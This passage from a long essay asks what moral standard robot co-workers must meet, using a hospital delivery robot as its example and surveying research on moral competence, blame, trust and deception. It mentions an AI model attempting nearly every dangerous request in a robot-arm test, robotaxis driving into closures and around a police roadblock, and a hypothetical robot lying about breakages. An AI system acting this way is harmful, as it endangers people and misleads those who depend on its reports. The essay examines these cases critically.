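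Sparing the robot blame is different because it changes how people respond to the robot, not what it has to do. Gogoshin (2021) writes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that it is almost a foregone conclusion that robots can't be morally responsible, partly because holding them accountable seems senseless. Gogoshin re-examines that conclusion by looking at how people hold one another responsible in practice. Malle and Scheutz give a reason for doing so. They say that people readily blame robots for breaking norms, both in imagined cases and in real interactions, and that blame is useful because it gives the offender reasons not to do the same thing again. Blame can only work this way on a robot that takes the criticism into account the next time it acts.

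A hospital could therefore choose not to blame its robot, but it would still have to correct it. If the pharmacist complains about the open drawer and the robot crushes another package a week later, she won't care much whether she should have complained to the robot or to its maker.

### Malle's components of moral competence

To decide which abilities a robot could lack, it helps to have a list of the abilities people use. Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements:

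- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary for representing those norms and talking about them
- moral cognition and affect, which include noticing that someone has broken a norm, judging how far they are to blame, and the feelings that go with this
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication, such as criticising, explaining, making excuses and apologising

They list what ordinary people expect of one another, without claiming that this is what "true" moral competence consists of, and they think people will expect at least some of it from robots that deal with them socially. An agent can have some of these abilities without others. A robot might be able to judge what others do, for instance, without being able to make moral decisions itself. Some of the abilities also come in degrees, as they do in children. A robot that assists patients and one that guards a building may need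 different abilities, and Malle wants each to have a level of moral competence adequate to its application.

The delivery robot needs norms, but only a few. Malle and Scheutz point out that people know which norms apply from cues such as the place, the time of day and the roles of those present. The norms range from concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, to values such as fairness, and their order of importance shifts with the context. Even in 2015 they thought AI could manage this if designers kept to a limited set of contexts, such as care in an old person's home. A hospital corridor is a limited context too. The robot needs norms for who goes first at the lift, when to be quiet, and not announcing which medicine it has brought for whom, but it doesn't need norms for dinner. It wouldn't even have to learn new norms as long as somebody updated it, although when a ward's customs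 changed, it would offend people until the next update.

A small moral vocabulary would be enough, since the robot mainly has to recognise a warning, a reproach or a plea for help. Language models now have a much larger one. Malle and Scheutz expected designers to build a network of norms before fully developing the other abilities, but a language model can talk fluently about blame and forgiveness and still break elementary norms. GPT-6 Astra, which attempted nearly every dangerous request in the robot-arm test, presumably had an excellent moral vocabulary. Staff who judge a robot by how well it talks about right and wrong are therefore likely to overestimate how ethically it will behave.

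In moral cognition, noticing that something bad has happened is easier than judging the person who did it. Malle and Scheutz use the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three quarters of people judge that she did it intentionally. They become surer if they hear that she was homeless and needed a shirt, and change their minds if they hear that she forgot to take it off before she left the fitting room. A security robot might need to draw such distinctions, but the delivery robot has no reason to work out whether the visitor who walked into its path was careless or upset. It does have to notice that a package is broken or that a man is falling.

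The robot doesn't have to feel anything. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, but they warn that people may take offence if a robot states a grave judgement coldly, because they expect others to show concern. This robot would probably only need to make a page about a fallen patient sound more urgent than one about a blocked lift.

A robot needs some ability to make decisions. According to Malle and Scheutz, young children notice many violations of norms but have trouble applying the same norms when they plan their own actions. A robot could have a similar fault. Its vision system might correctly label the man at the handrail as a person in distress while its route planner treated him as an obstacle and steered round him. Malle and Scheutz describe a fuller ability, reasoned choice, in which an agent sets out its options, looks for relevant information,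 weighs values and probabilities, and settles on a course that it can still revise. The delivery robot could have a reduced version, with a ranking of errands and a rule for when to page someone, as long as its actions depend on what it notices.

As for communication, the robot needn't criticise anybody, and staff would probably resent it if it did. It must tell the pharmacist the truth about the package. If the stores manager asks why his linen is late, it should be able to say that a medicine came first, and leave the hospital to defend the ranking. So the robot can lack most of what people mean by justification, but it must be able to say honestly what it did and which rule it followed.

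Malle and Scheutz themselves point out a difficulty with this reduced robot. They suggest people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with obligations and some rights, if it seems to have norms and at least one of the other four elements. The delivery robot would meet that condition. A patient who hears it apologise for blocking the way may assume it would also notice if she looked ill, and may not call for help. A lower standard is safe only if people know where the robot's competence ends, and its politeness could mislead them about that.

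### Deception, pills and a child's game

How high the standard must be also depends on what could go wrong. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked people about two situations in which a small deception might keep somebody happy. In one, an older adult gets frustrated while sorting pills, and a deception could keep the person engaged. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and the opponent, an adult or a robot, could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat. A mistake in sorting pills can kill, while the game risks only frustration.

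A hundred lay people gave their own opinions in January 2020, and a month later 22 ethics experts answered from the standpoint of several ethical theories. In a mild version, the adult and the child had each made one mistake. In a serious version, the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. Chen and colleagues tested whether respondents treated deception differently in the two situations. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if respondents really drew no distinction. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

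| Basis of the answers | Mild version | Serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people's own views | 0.055 | below 0.001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

When the problems were mild, only the answers based on the ethics of care, a theory that starts from our relationships with people who depend on us, differed significantly. When the problems were serious, the answers differed significantly on every basis except social justice theory, and deception was less acceptable with the pills than in the game.

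The expert results depend on very few people's answers. The test counts only respondents who answered differently about the two situations, and Chen and colleagues left out every "uncertain" answer, which made up 22% of the experts' answers on pills and 38% of those on the game. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.031 if six people answered differently, all in the same direction, and 0.063 if five did. One expert's answer could therefore account for the difference between the results for the ethics of care and Kantian ethics in the mild version.

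It is also uncertain whether the stakes explain the result. The two situations involve people of different ages, and many adults let children win at games without thinking of it as deceit. The p-values don't show why the gap widened in the serious version. Respondents may have become stricter about the pills, or more willing to let a child win after five defeats. Still, Chen and colleagues' explanation, that serious mistakes with pills can have serious consequences, is plausible, and the lay people's answers in the serious version are hard to attribute to chance.

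If this argument is right, a robot that plays games could meet a lower standard of honesty than one that handles medicines. But the delivery robot carries both medicines and pillowcases, and may not know which are in a sealed package. A designer could try to teach it to estimate how much each untruth matters, but it would be cheaper and safer to have it tell the truth about every package. A robot with limited judgement may therefore need a stricter rule about honesty than a person, who can tell when a white lie is harmless.

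### Enough trust to get on with the task

The same reasoning applies to trust. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* that a team of people and robots needs the minimum trust that lets it get on with its mission. To satisfice is to settle for good enough instead of looking for the best. They describe a ladder of trust that team members move up and down as the situation changes.

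Hunt and colleagues divide trust into three parts. Capability is whether a teammate is the right one for the task and situation. Predictability is whether it acts in a way that fits the team's goals and principles and suits the circumstances. Integrity is whether it acts to support the team and those principles. Each member keeps a running estimate of these for every other member, and a task can go ahead once the relevant estimates reach a threshold. Hunt and colleagues assume that a whole team is only as trustworthy as its weakest member, but a weak member needn't hold up a task it has no part in.

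To represent the estimates, they propose a network of linked probabilities that changes after each event:

P(Rᵢ) = P(Rᵢ₋₁) + f(w_c)

Here P(Rᵢ₋₁) is the estimate before event i, P(Rᵢ) is the estimate after it, and f(w_c) is a positive or negative amount that experts set for context c. For example, if a goal consists of two tasks and one counts nine times as much as the other, finishing the one that counts more raises the estimate that the team has achieved the goal from 0 to 90%.

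Hunt and colleagues treat integrity as a property of single actions rather than a trait of character, so that a robot can estimate it without a theory of other minds. A selfish action may be neutral if it affects no teammate, but count against the agent if the agent could have helped someone instead. Over time these judgements add up to a reputation. To test the idea, they designed a search exercise in which people and wheeled robots scan tags that mark hazards. Each scan uses some of the robot's energy, so the robot can either save its battery or help the team. At set intervals, team members rate what their teammates are doing. The 2023 paper describes the exercise but reports no results from it.

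Hunt and colleagues also think engineers can give robots goals and legal principles, but they doubt that anyone can write down social values clearly enough for a machine to judge actions by them. They would leave those values to the people who take part in the work or oversee it. This division of moral work is a principled reason for a lower standard, since the robot only has to pursue the team's goals within the rules, while people decide what is worth doing in cases the rules don't cover.

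A ward could apply this by starting the robot on linen, which requires little trust, and moving it to routine and then urgent medicines as its record improved. But the man at the handrail may stumble while the robot is carrying linen, so even the least demanding errand can suddenly require more of the robot than anyone has checked. He also isn't a member of the team, and his interests count in the team's estimates only as far as its principles protect him.

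A busy team may trust a robot enough to work beside it even if it lies about breakages, as long as nobody has caught it lying. The minimum trust a team needs to keep working is therefore not the same as minimal ethical competence, though a robot that couldn't earn that trust would be useless.

### Working dogs

People have worked for thousands of years with animals that have no grasp of ethics in the human sense, which may be the best evidence that a co-worker doesn't need one. Sullins uses the guide dog to argue that we needn't treat every technology as a mere tool. He is willing to call a domesticated dog a technology because humans have bred dogs for their own purposes. Yet when a guide dog leads a blind person safely through a city, we praise the dog as well as the trainer's skill. Sullins offers two explanations. The less controversial one is that a thing that does its job well has as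 much moral value as the actions it makes possible. The other is that a dog has wants and a welfare of its own, which may give it rights and even some meagre responsibilities.

A guide dog shares responsibility with its trainer and owner, much as Sullins thinks a robot shares it with the people around it. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because no robot at the time or in the near future would be as cognitively robust as a guide dog. But he wrote that some robots already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer. Guide dogs also learn to refuse an order to step into traffic, which is close to what people want from a robot co-worker, and they do it without any theory of right and wrong.

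Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, thinks the comparison between robots and dogs fails more fundamentally. A dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it. Dogs of the same breed behave alike in very different homes, which suggests that much of their behaviour doesn't come from their owners. A machine's behaviour, however, comes entirely from human intervention. Balogh holds that a nature independent of human design is a sign of agency and a condition of moral responsibility, and concludes that a guide dog, unlike a robot, can share in responsibility.

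Balogh considers several objections. Training and selective breeding may look like programming, but trainers and breeders have to work with biological material that resists them, whereas engineers choose everything in a machine. A robot that learns may seem to form its own character, but its designers determined how it learns. And although natural selection shaped the dog, nobody can show that it did so intentionally, whereas engineers plainly act with intention.

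The argument relies heavily on the idea of an independent nature, but a wolf has one and nobody holds it responsible for killing a sheep. Courts stopped putting animals on trial long ago, and if a dog bites someone, they consider whether its owner is liable. Balogh also relies on the claim that humans completely understand a robot's circuits and wrote its instructions. That claim is weaker support when a large language model controls the robot, because the robot's makers can know every circuit and still be unable to say what it will do in a new corridor. But the practical warning doesn't depend on these points. Balogh imagines someone who takes control of a spouse's self-driving car to kill the spouse for the life insurance, and then benefits from the confusion over whether the car was responsible. If we compare robots to dogs, we should also apply the comparison to their owners' responsibility.

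van Wynsberghe and Robbins use a different dog to reach a different conclusion. Training makes their therapy dog safe and reliable, but they don't think it makes it a *moral* dog. On their view the responsibility stays with the people who train the dog and bring it into the home.

Their comparison suits a robot with a single harmless task and a person beside it. It suits the delivery robot less well, because nobody gives a therapy dog conflicting orders about medicines or asks it who broke something. Many dogs, without being trained to, will also go up to someone who is crying or has fallen. We can do without moral reasoning in a dog partly because it is already a social animal. A robot pays attention to a person in trouble only if its makers designed it to.

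### Children

Children come closer to what a robot co-worker needs, because they can follow rules, explain themselves and tell the truth. Asaro puts them partway along his scale of moral agency. He notes that they can't sign contracts or buy tobacco, and that we don't hold them fully responsible for what they do. Parents carry more of the responsibility until the child grows up. Asaro thinks designers might likewise one day stop being responsible for a robot that had developed far enough, but until then people are responsible for it.

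He also limits what we can expect of a robot to its field of work. A self-driving car that carries a fugitive across a state line may break a law, but he wouldn't hold the car responsible, because that law has nothing to do with driving. Similarly, if a thief hid stolen drugs among the linen, nobody could complain that the delivery robot had failed to stop him, though the hospital might still have to explain why the drawers were so easy to open.

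Bryson (2015) objects to comparing robot makers with parents. Parents shape a child, but they can't decide how many limbs it has or what kind of light it can see. She argues that people can define everything about a robot, including its goals and what it can know, within the limits of physics and computation, so building one is more like writing a novel or building a house. On her view, a manufacturer can't say that its robot has a difficult temperament, as a parent can fairly say of a child.

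She overstates how much control developers have over today's robots, because nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line. But this doesn't give the manufacturer a parent's excuse. Parents can only have children whose behaviour they can't fully predict, whereas a company chooses to train such a system and chooses when to sell it.

We put up with children's lapses because making mistakes is how they become adults, but a robot may make the same mistake for years unless somebody corrects it. We also don't give children jobs like delivering medicines in a hospital, as we might a robot. Living happily with children shows that a community can include members with limited moral ability, but it doesn't show that such ability is enough for a job.

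### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also discusses dogs but concentrates on their handlers. He considers AI systems that are both autonomous and opaque, meaning that people can't follow how they reach their decisions. He proposes that people who work with such a system should think of themselves as its handlers rather than its users. He writes mainly about war, where decisions are fast and often lethal, but also has medicine in mind.

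Wood finds other writers' comparisons less helpful. Some liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but he argues that the wrong of using child soldiers distorts the discussion, and that frightened children are too unpredictable to be a good model for a weapon an army could lawfully use. Others liken a person working with an AI system to a centaur, half human and half horse. But a centaur is one creature, whereas an AI system can do things the person never intended.

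A dog and its handler come to trust each other through familiarity, even though the handler can't see into the dog's mind. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than transparency. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what it is. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present during the system's training and to try to trick or break it, so that they learn where it fails. They should then decide when it is safe to let the system act, and take part in later repairs and retraining. Because the handler decides when to let the system act, the handler is responsible for what happens next. This is meant to settle the worry that nobody is responsible for harm done by a machine that nobody fully controls.

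Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has limits. A dog's mistake involves only that dog, but many machines on a network can share the same fault. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, while AI systems go wrong through bad data, programming errors or an enemy's interference. Dogs can be sincere, but it is unclear whether an AI system could be. Attachment is also a problem, because armies buy bomb disposal robots to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood cites reports of a bomb disposal soldier who brought in a wrecked robot with tears in his eyes and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

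The proposal is attractive for robot co-workers because it allows the machine to fall well below a human standard, with a competent person making up the difference. But it was designed for professionals who train with one system for a long time. In a hospital, dozens of nurses load the delivery robot, most of them know it only slightly, and visitors don't know it at all. If the hospital names a handler, that person will probably watch a whole fleet from an office. A dog's character also doesn't change over a weekend, whereas a robot may get new software that makes the handler's feel for it worthless.

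It is fair to hold handlers responsible only if they have the powers Wood gives them. In his scheme, handlers help to train the system, can refuse to use it and have a say in how engineers fix it. If a hospital gave a porter the title of handler but none of these powers, the porter would take the blame for a system they didn't control.

From an office, a good handler could still answer the delivery robot's page about the antibiotic and the linen, and go through its records with the pharmacist. He could also take it off the wards if it kept driving too fast past side rooms. But unless he happened to be watching the right camera, he wouldn't know about the man at the handrail until the robot told him.

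## The case for a human standard or a stricter one

When we make allowances for dogs, children and trainees, we assume they can't do better. Some roboticists think robots could behave better than a competent adult. If they are right, a hospital has less excuse for using a robot that behaves worse.

### Saints and soldiers

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, dismissed Asimov's laws as laws for slaves and wanted robots to behave more like ethical people. He gave a formula for what a consequentialist robot would add up for each action open to it:

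Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the happiness or well-being of person i, and wᵢ is how much that person counts. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Few people could always act as utilitarians, because they would have to skip the cinema and give the ticket money to a vaccination charity. A robot has no desire to see the film, so Gips suggests that robots could be flawless "moral saints", and that a government or a rich philanthropist could release thousands of them to help people.

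He immediately wonders whether we would like the consequences. A hospital might not, because a saintly delivery robot could abandon its antibiotic to keep a lonely patient company on another floor. But a hospital could use one part of the idea by giving the robot's own interests no weight. Such a robot would never hurry past someone because its shift was ending, unless its designers had reintroduced selfishness by scoring it on deliveries.

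Arkin is more modest in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where he expects robots to behave more ethically than soldiers in battle, but not perfectly. He has designed software to keep armed robots within the laws of war. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by kicking them or damaging their property needlessly. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as soldiers with low levels. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

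Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might behave more ethically than a person, and two of them apply well to an ordinary workplace. First, a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so an armed one has no need to shoot first, and a delivery robot can let a runaway trolley hit it instead of swerving into a patient. Second, it has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, so it won't snap at a confused old man as a porter might at the end of a double shift. The gain is smaller in a hospital than in war, though, because hospital work rarely drives people to cruelty.

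Arkin's points about perception and judgement are less convincing outside a laboratory. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before they act. A delivery robot could check the pharmacy's records instantly, but may still be worse than a porter at noticing that a patient is frightened. Arkin also hopes robots will avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. However, a robot can misread a scene just as persistently if its training never covered anything similar.

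His last reason is that a robot in a mixed team could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and that its presence alone might deter them. In a hospital, such a robot could expose a nurse who hits a patient. But it would also record every shortcut the staff took, and they might refuse to work near it.

Robots therefore have an advantage over people mainly because they don't lose their temper or feel temptation. This supports a stricter standard for robots where human lapses come from tiredness, fear or self-interest. We blame a porter less for lying about a broken package if he lied because he was afraid of losing his job. A robot has no such fear, so its makers can't use that excuse for it.

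### Many copies of one worker

A hospital might have reason to demand more of a robot than of a human porter, even if both were equally good at the work. Robots that run the same software share its flaws, so if one mishandles a situation, the others probably will too.

The fact that robots are copies supports a stricter standard only because their failures coincide, while human porters' failures are mostly independent. A fleet makes more mistakes than one person does, but so does an equally large group of people. Suppose, with invented numbers here and in the next two examples, that each robot ignores somebody in trouble once in ten years. A thousand robots would then do it 100 times a year, and so would a thousand porters with the same failing.

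Suppose a porter overlooks one stumbling patient in 20. If two porters pass a patient and their lapses are independent, both overlook him one time in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). With three porters, it is one time in 8,000. Suppose a robot also overlooks one in 20, because its software doesn't recognise people who stumble while holding a drip stand. Other robots with the same software overlook the same patients, so however many robots pass, one stumbling patient in 20 gets no help from them.

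A shared flaw can also cause many robots to fail on the same day. If a thousand porters in a chain of hospitals each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering a wrong drug on a given day, an average of one does so each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is about one in nine million. A thousand robots could have the same average if a faulty update made all of them deliver a wrong drug on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. The pharmacies could hardly cope with a thousand errors in one day.

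A failure rate that we tolerate in a person may be too high for a fleet of robots whose failures overlap, even if the average harm is the same. How much stricter the standard should be depends on how much the failures overlap. A hospital can reduce the overlap by updating a few robots at a time, or by keeping enough people in the corridors to notice what the robots miss. Shared software also has an advantage, since one good correction repairs every copy, while a thousand porters would each have to learn the lesson. But anyone who finds a trick that makes one robot unlock its drawers can use it in every hospital whose robots run the same software.

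A badly behaved fleet might also affect how people treat each other. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which unfair treatment by a machine desensitised people to wrongdoing more than unfair treatment by a human did, and made them less helpful afterwards. If this also happens at work, a robot that pushes ahead of people at every lift makes them less helpful to each other as well as delaying them by a few seconds.

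### Who people want to make the decision

Many people object to a machine making a moral decision at all. Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies of this aversion. In each of the first four, about 220 to 240 people from the United States and Canada read that either a human or a machine would make, or had made, a decision that could cost lives or keep someone in prison. They then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

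| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life and death on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile examples, the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result, so participants couldn't have been objecting only to worse outcomes. Later studies found the aversion even when things turned out well. Bigman and Gray trace part of it to the belief that machines lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for its ability to think and plan and 1.20 for its ability to feel. They rated the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion, as did stressing that it had more expertise than the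 human, but making it seem more able to feel did not.

These ratings measure whom people want to make the decisions, but not how well a machine must behave if it makes them. Someone who gives a machine 1.69 may want to hold it to a stricter standard, or may agree with Sharkey that it shouldn't make such decisions at all. The examples are also far more dramatic than most of what happens in a hospital corridor.

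Newer work suggests that the aversion depends heavily on the details of the decision. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one when it withdrew life support from a patient, who was usually unconscious. It made no difference whether the AI decided or only recommended, which doesn't fit well with Bigman and Gray's finding about advice. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on or actively ended the patient's life, for example by removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the gap.

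A delivery robot makes no such decisions, but the pattern may still apply to it. People seem most suspicious of a machine when it takes something away from a person who hasn't asked for that. If the pattern holds here, staff would object more to a robot that cancelled a patient's delivery on its own judgement than to one that cancelled it because the patient had refused the drug.

### Blame for the same choice

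Other researchers have asked how much people blame a robot and a human for the same choice. Many use a dilemma that Malle and his colleagues introduced in 2015. Four miners are trapped on a train with no brakes and will die when it hits a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found in three studies that people blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, and the robot more for leaving it alone. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* found similar judgements in Japan.

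One explanation is that people can imagine freezing in the repairman's place, so they excuse him a little, but not the robot. Intentions may matter as well. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomized experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. If so, the robot would get less credit than the repairman for good intentions.

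An experiment in *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) complicates this. It gave the mine dilemma to 1,002 American adults in August 2025. Each participant judged one of four things: the repairman, the robot, the robot with a reminder that company engineers had programmed it, or the engineers' decision to program it to switch the train.

| What participants judged | Switching is permissible | Switching is what should happen |
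|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column could easily be chance (p = 0.143). When the materials mentioned the programmers, the share of people who found it permissible for the robot to sacrifice the single miner dropped by about nine points, which is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.027 compared with the repairman). People's views on what the programmed robot should do didn't differ significantly from their views on what the repairman should do. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter rules because programmers have time and foresight, while someone at the scene has to decide under pressure. This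 is a good reason for a stricter standard whatever the survey results are, because a robot's designers have months to prepare for a falling patient, which a porter has to react to in a second.

The wider evidence on blame is mixed, as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites studies in which people often blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, and others in which they blamed artificial agents less than humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who’s to Blame?*, ran three studies about driving, medicine and military decisions and found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. They conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

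Judging a robot strictly can also make people more lenient towards everyone else. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* reports that participants in a manufacturing task blamed a highly autonomous robot more than a less autonomous one, and blamed themselves and others less. Bonnefon describes the reverse effect in driving, where people partly excuse a self-driving car after a crash if it has a manual mode, even when nobody could have taken over in time. Neither tendency is a good guide to what a robot ought to do, or to who should be held responsible for it.

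### Waymo and the freeway ban

Driverless taxis are the nearest thing to a large fleet of robots among the public. Waymo, the biggest American operator, claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Yet on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

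The DMV cited two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo said the closure incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company also suspended freeway rides in other states.

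A robot car can be safer than human drivers on average and still be more dangerous to some people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles everywhere, and that one mile in a thousand is in a closure. A robot car that caused 0.17 crashes per million miles elsewhere and 10 in closures would average 0.18. It would be 82% safer than human drivers overall but ten times as dangerous to the people repairing the road. Nothing suggests that Waymo's real figures look like this. But road workers could fairly say that safer streets elsewhere don't make up for a danger to them. The DMV's statement mentioned the workers, vehicles and equipment inside the zones.

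The closures also illustrate the argument from copies. Freedom Bunker reports that seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed lanes on a single day in May. The company paused freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its cars. It said in its recall filing that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars returned to freeways in July with new software, but by November they were driving into closures again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the company had recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The corrections reached every car, but the one for closures didn't solve the problem.

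If three human drivers had followed one another into the closure, the police could have fined them without restricting anyone else. The DMV restricted every driverless Waymo in the state, which makes sense if the fleet is in effect one driver with thousands of cars. Although the incursions are rare per car, that one driver kept making them after a warning, and a person who did the same might well lose their licence. California may therefore have applied something close to the ordinary human standard.

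In 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). California acted even though nobody had died. A driver who tries to get around a police roadblock is wrong to do so even if there is room to pass, because the officers have a right to stop traffic and may know of a danger the driver can't see. People who work behind traffic cones also need drivers to treat the cones as a barrier rather than as one hazard to weigh against others.

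The DMV based its order on safety and left the cars on city streets, and Waymo can return to freeways by showing that its system reliably detects and responds to closures and emergency vehicles. The order therefore doesn't require cars to reason morally. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a good average record doesn't excuse repeated misconduct in a recognisable kind of situation. A delivery robot that bumped into fewer people than the porters did, but regularly drove through a cordon around a patient being resuscitated, would deserve a similar ban.

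### Different norms for robots

Talk of higher and lower standards assumes that robots and people should follow the same norms. Aeon's *Raising Good Robots* explains why Immanuel Kant would probably have agreed. He thought morality guides any rational agent that can choose wrongly, so a robot that made reasoned choices would be bound by the same rules as we are. That argument doesn't cover a robot that makes no such choices, so different norms might apply to it.

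Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves defend it in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017). They argue that moral duties and prohibitions don't apply to what robots do, because robots aren't moral agents. Even if it is wrong for a person to kill one human being to save five, a robot that does so doesn't necessarily act wrongly. They conclude that we should want robots to act like consequentialists, even if consequentialism is false. But the people who build robots are moral agents, and the three philosophers add that it can be wrong to build a robot of this kind. Chen and Xie's participants made a similar distinction, since they were stricter when they considered the programmers.

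Ordinary people seem to accept part of this. Chen and Xie summarize earlier research as showing that people expect much the same of humans and robots when a death is a side effect of saving others. When saving others requires using the victim as a means, more people think a robot should do it than think a human should. But people can expect a machine to reason this way without welcoming it. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found in four studies with 2,604 participants that people distrust moral advisers who reason like utilitarians.

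People also want robots to consider who is innocent, not just how many people they can save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which a robot could rescue either one innocent accident victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

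Separate norms for robots and people would be awkward in a team, because each acts on the other's advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) consider a robot that advises a human co-worker in a dilemma like the one with the trains. It could recommend doing nothing, which often brings the human less blame, or recommend the action people would expect of a robot. If it recommended the action expected of a robot, its co-worker might be blamed for following its advice.

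The hospital robot's standards would most plausibly differ from a human's in undramatic ways. It should nearly always give way in a corridor, because it loses only time by waiting, though that time may matter to a patient. It should accept damage to itself to spare a person a bruise, which would be too much to ask of a porter. A different standard is harder to justify when it allows the robot to use people as a means. Suppose a bed with a patient on it is rolling towards three visitors, and the robot can stop it only by pushing a nurse into its path. A robot that maximised good results might push her. Perhaps it would do nothing wrong, if robots can't do wrong, but nurses who knew it was designed to act this way would have good reason to avoid it.

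## Experiments on trust in robots that do wrong

Researchers can't ethically build a robot that pushes nurses to see who will still work with it, but they can test milder offences. The results will help show whether a robot's makers can concentrate on competence. They can if people trust a robot as long as it does its job well, but not if people stop trusting a competent robot once it cheats them or knowingly puts them at risk, as Kuipers's account of exploitation predicts.

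A fair test has to separate the effect of bad conduct from the effect of bad results. A ward goes without its medicine whether the delivery robot loses the package or hides it. If nurses trust the robot less when it hides the package, they are reacting to more than the missing medicine. Several research groups have used games to make comparisons of this kind, and their results partly conflict.

### Measuring performance trust and moral trust

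Many of these experiments use a questionnaire by Malle and Daniel Ullman, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. They began with 62 words connected with trust, which they took from dictionaries, earlier research and other questionnaires, according to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024). HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) gives the 16 items that remained after they had shortened the list twice. They form four groups of four:

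| Kind of trust | Aspect | Two of the four items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | "consistent" and "predictable" |
| Performance trust | Capable | "competent" and "skilled" |
| Moral trust | Sincere | "candid" and "genuine" |
| Moral trust | Ethical | "has integrity" and "principled" |

A nurse who had worked near the hospital robot for a week would rate how well each item describes it, on a scale from 0 to 7, or answer "does not fit". Her score for each aspect of trust is the average of its four items. A newer version of the questionnaire has 20 items and adds benevolence to moral trust, with words such as "kind" and "considerate".

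Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether people's ratings of a robot change with its behaviour. In an online study, 759 adults read about a robot that worked in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane. The airport robot, for example, chose suspicious travellers for pat-downs. Participants rated the robot, read how it was behaving a month later, and rated it again. In some versions, it completed its task more often or less often than before. In others, it had begun to follow all of the airport's procedures or to disregard them.

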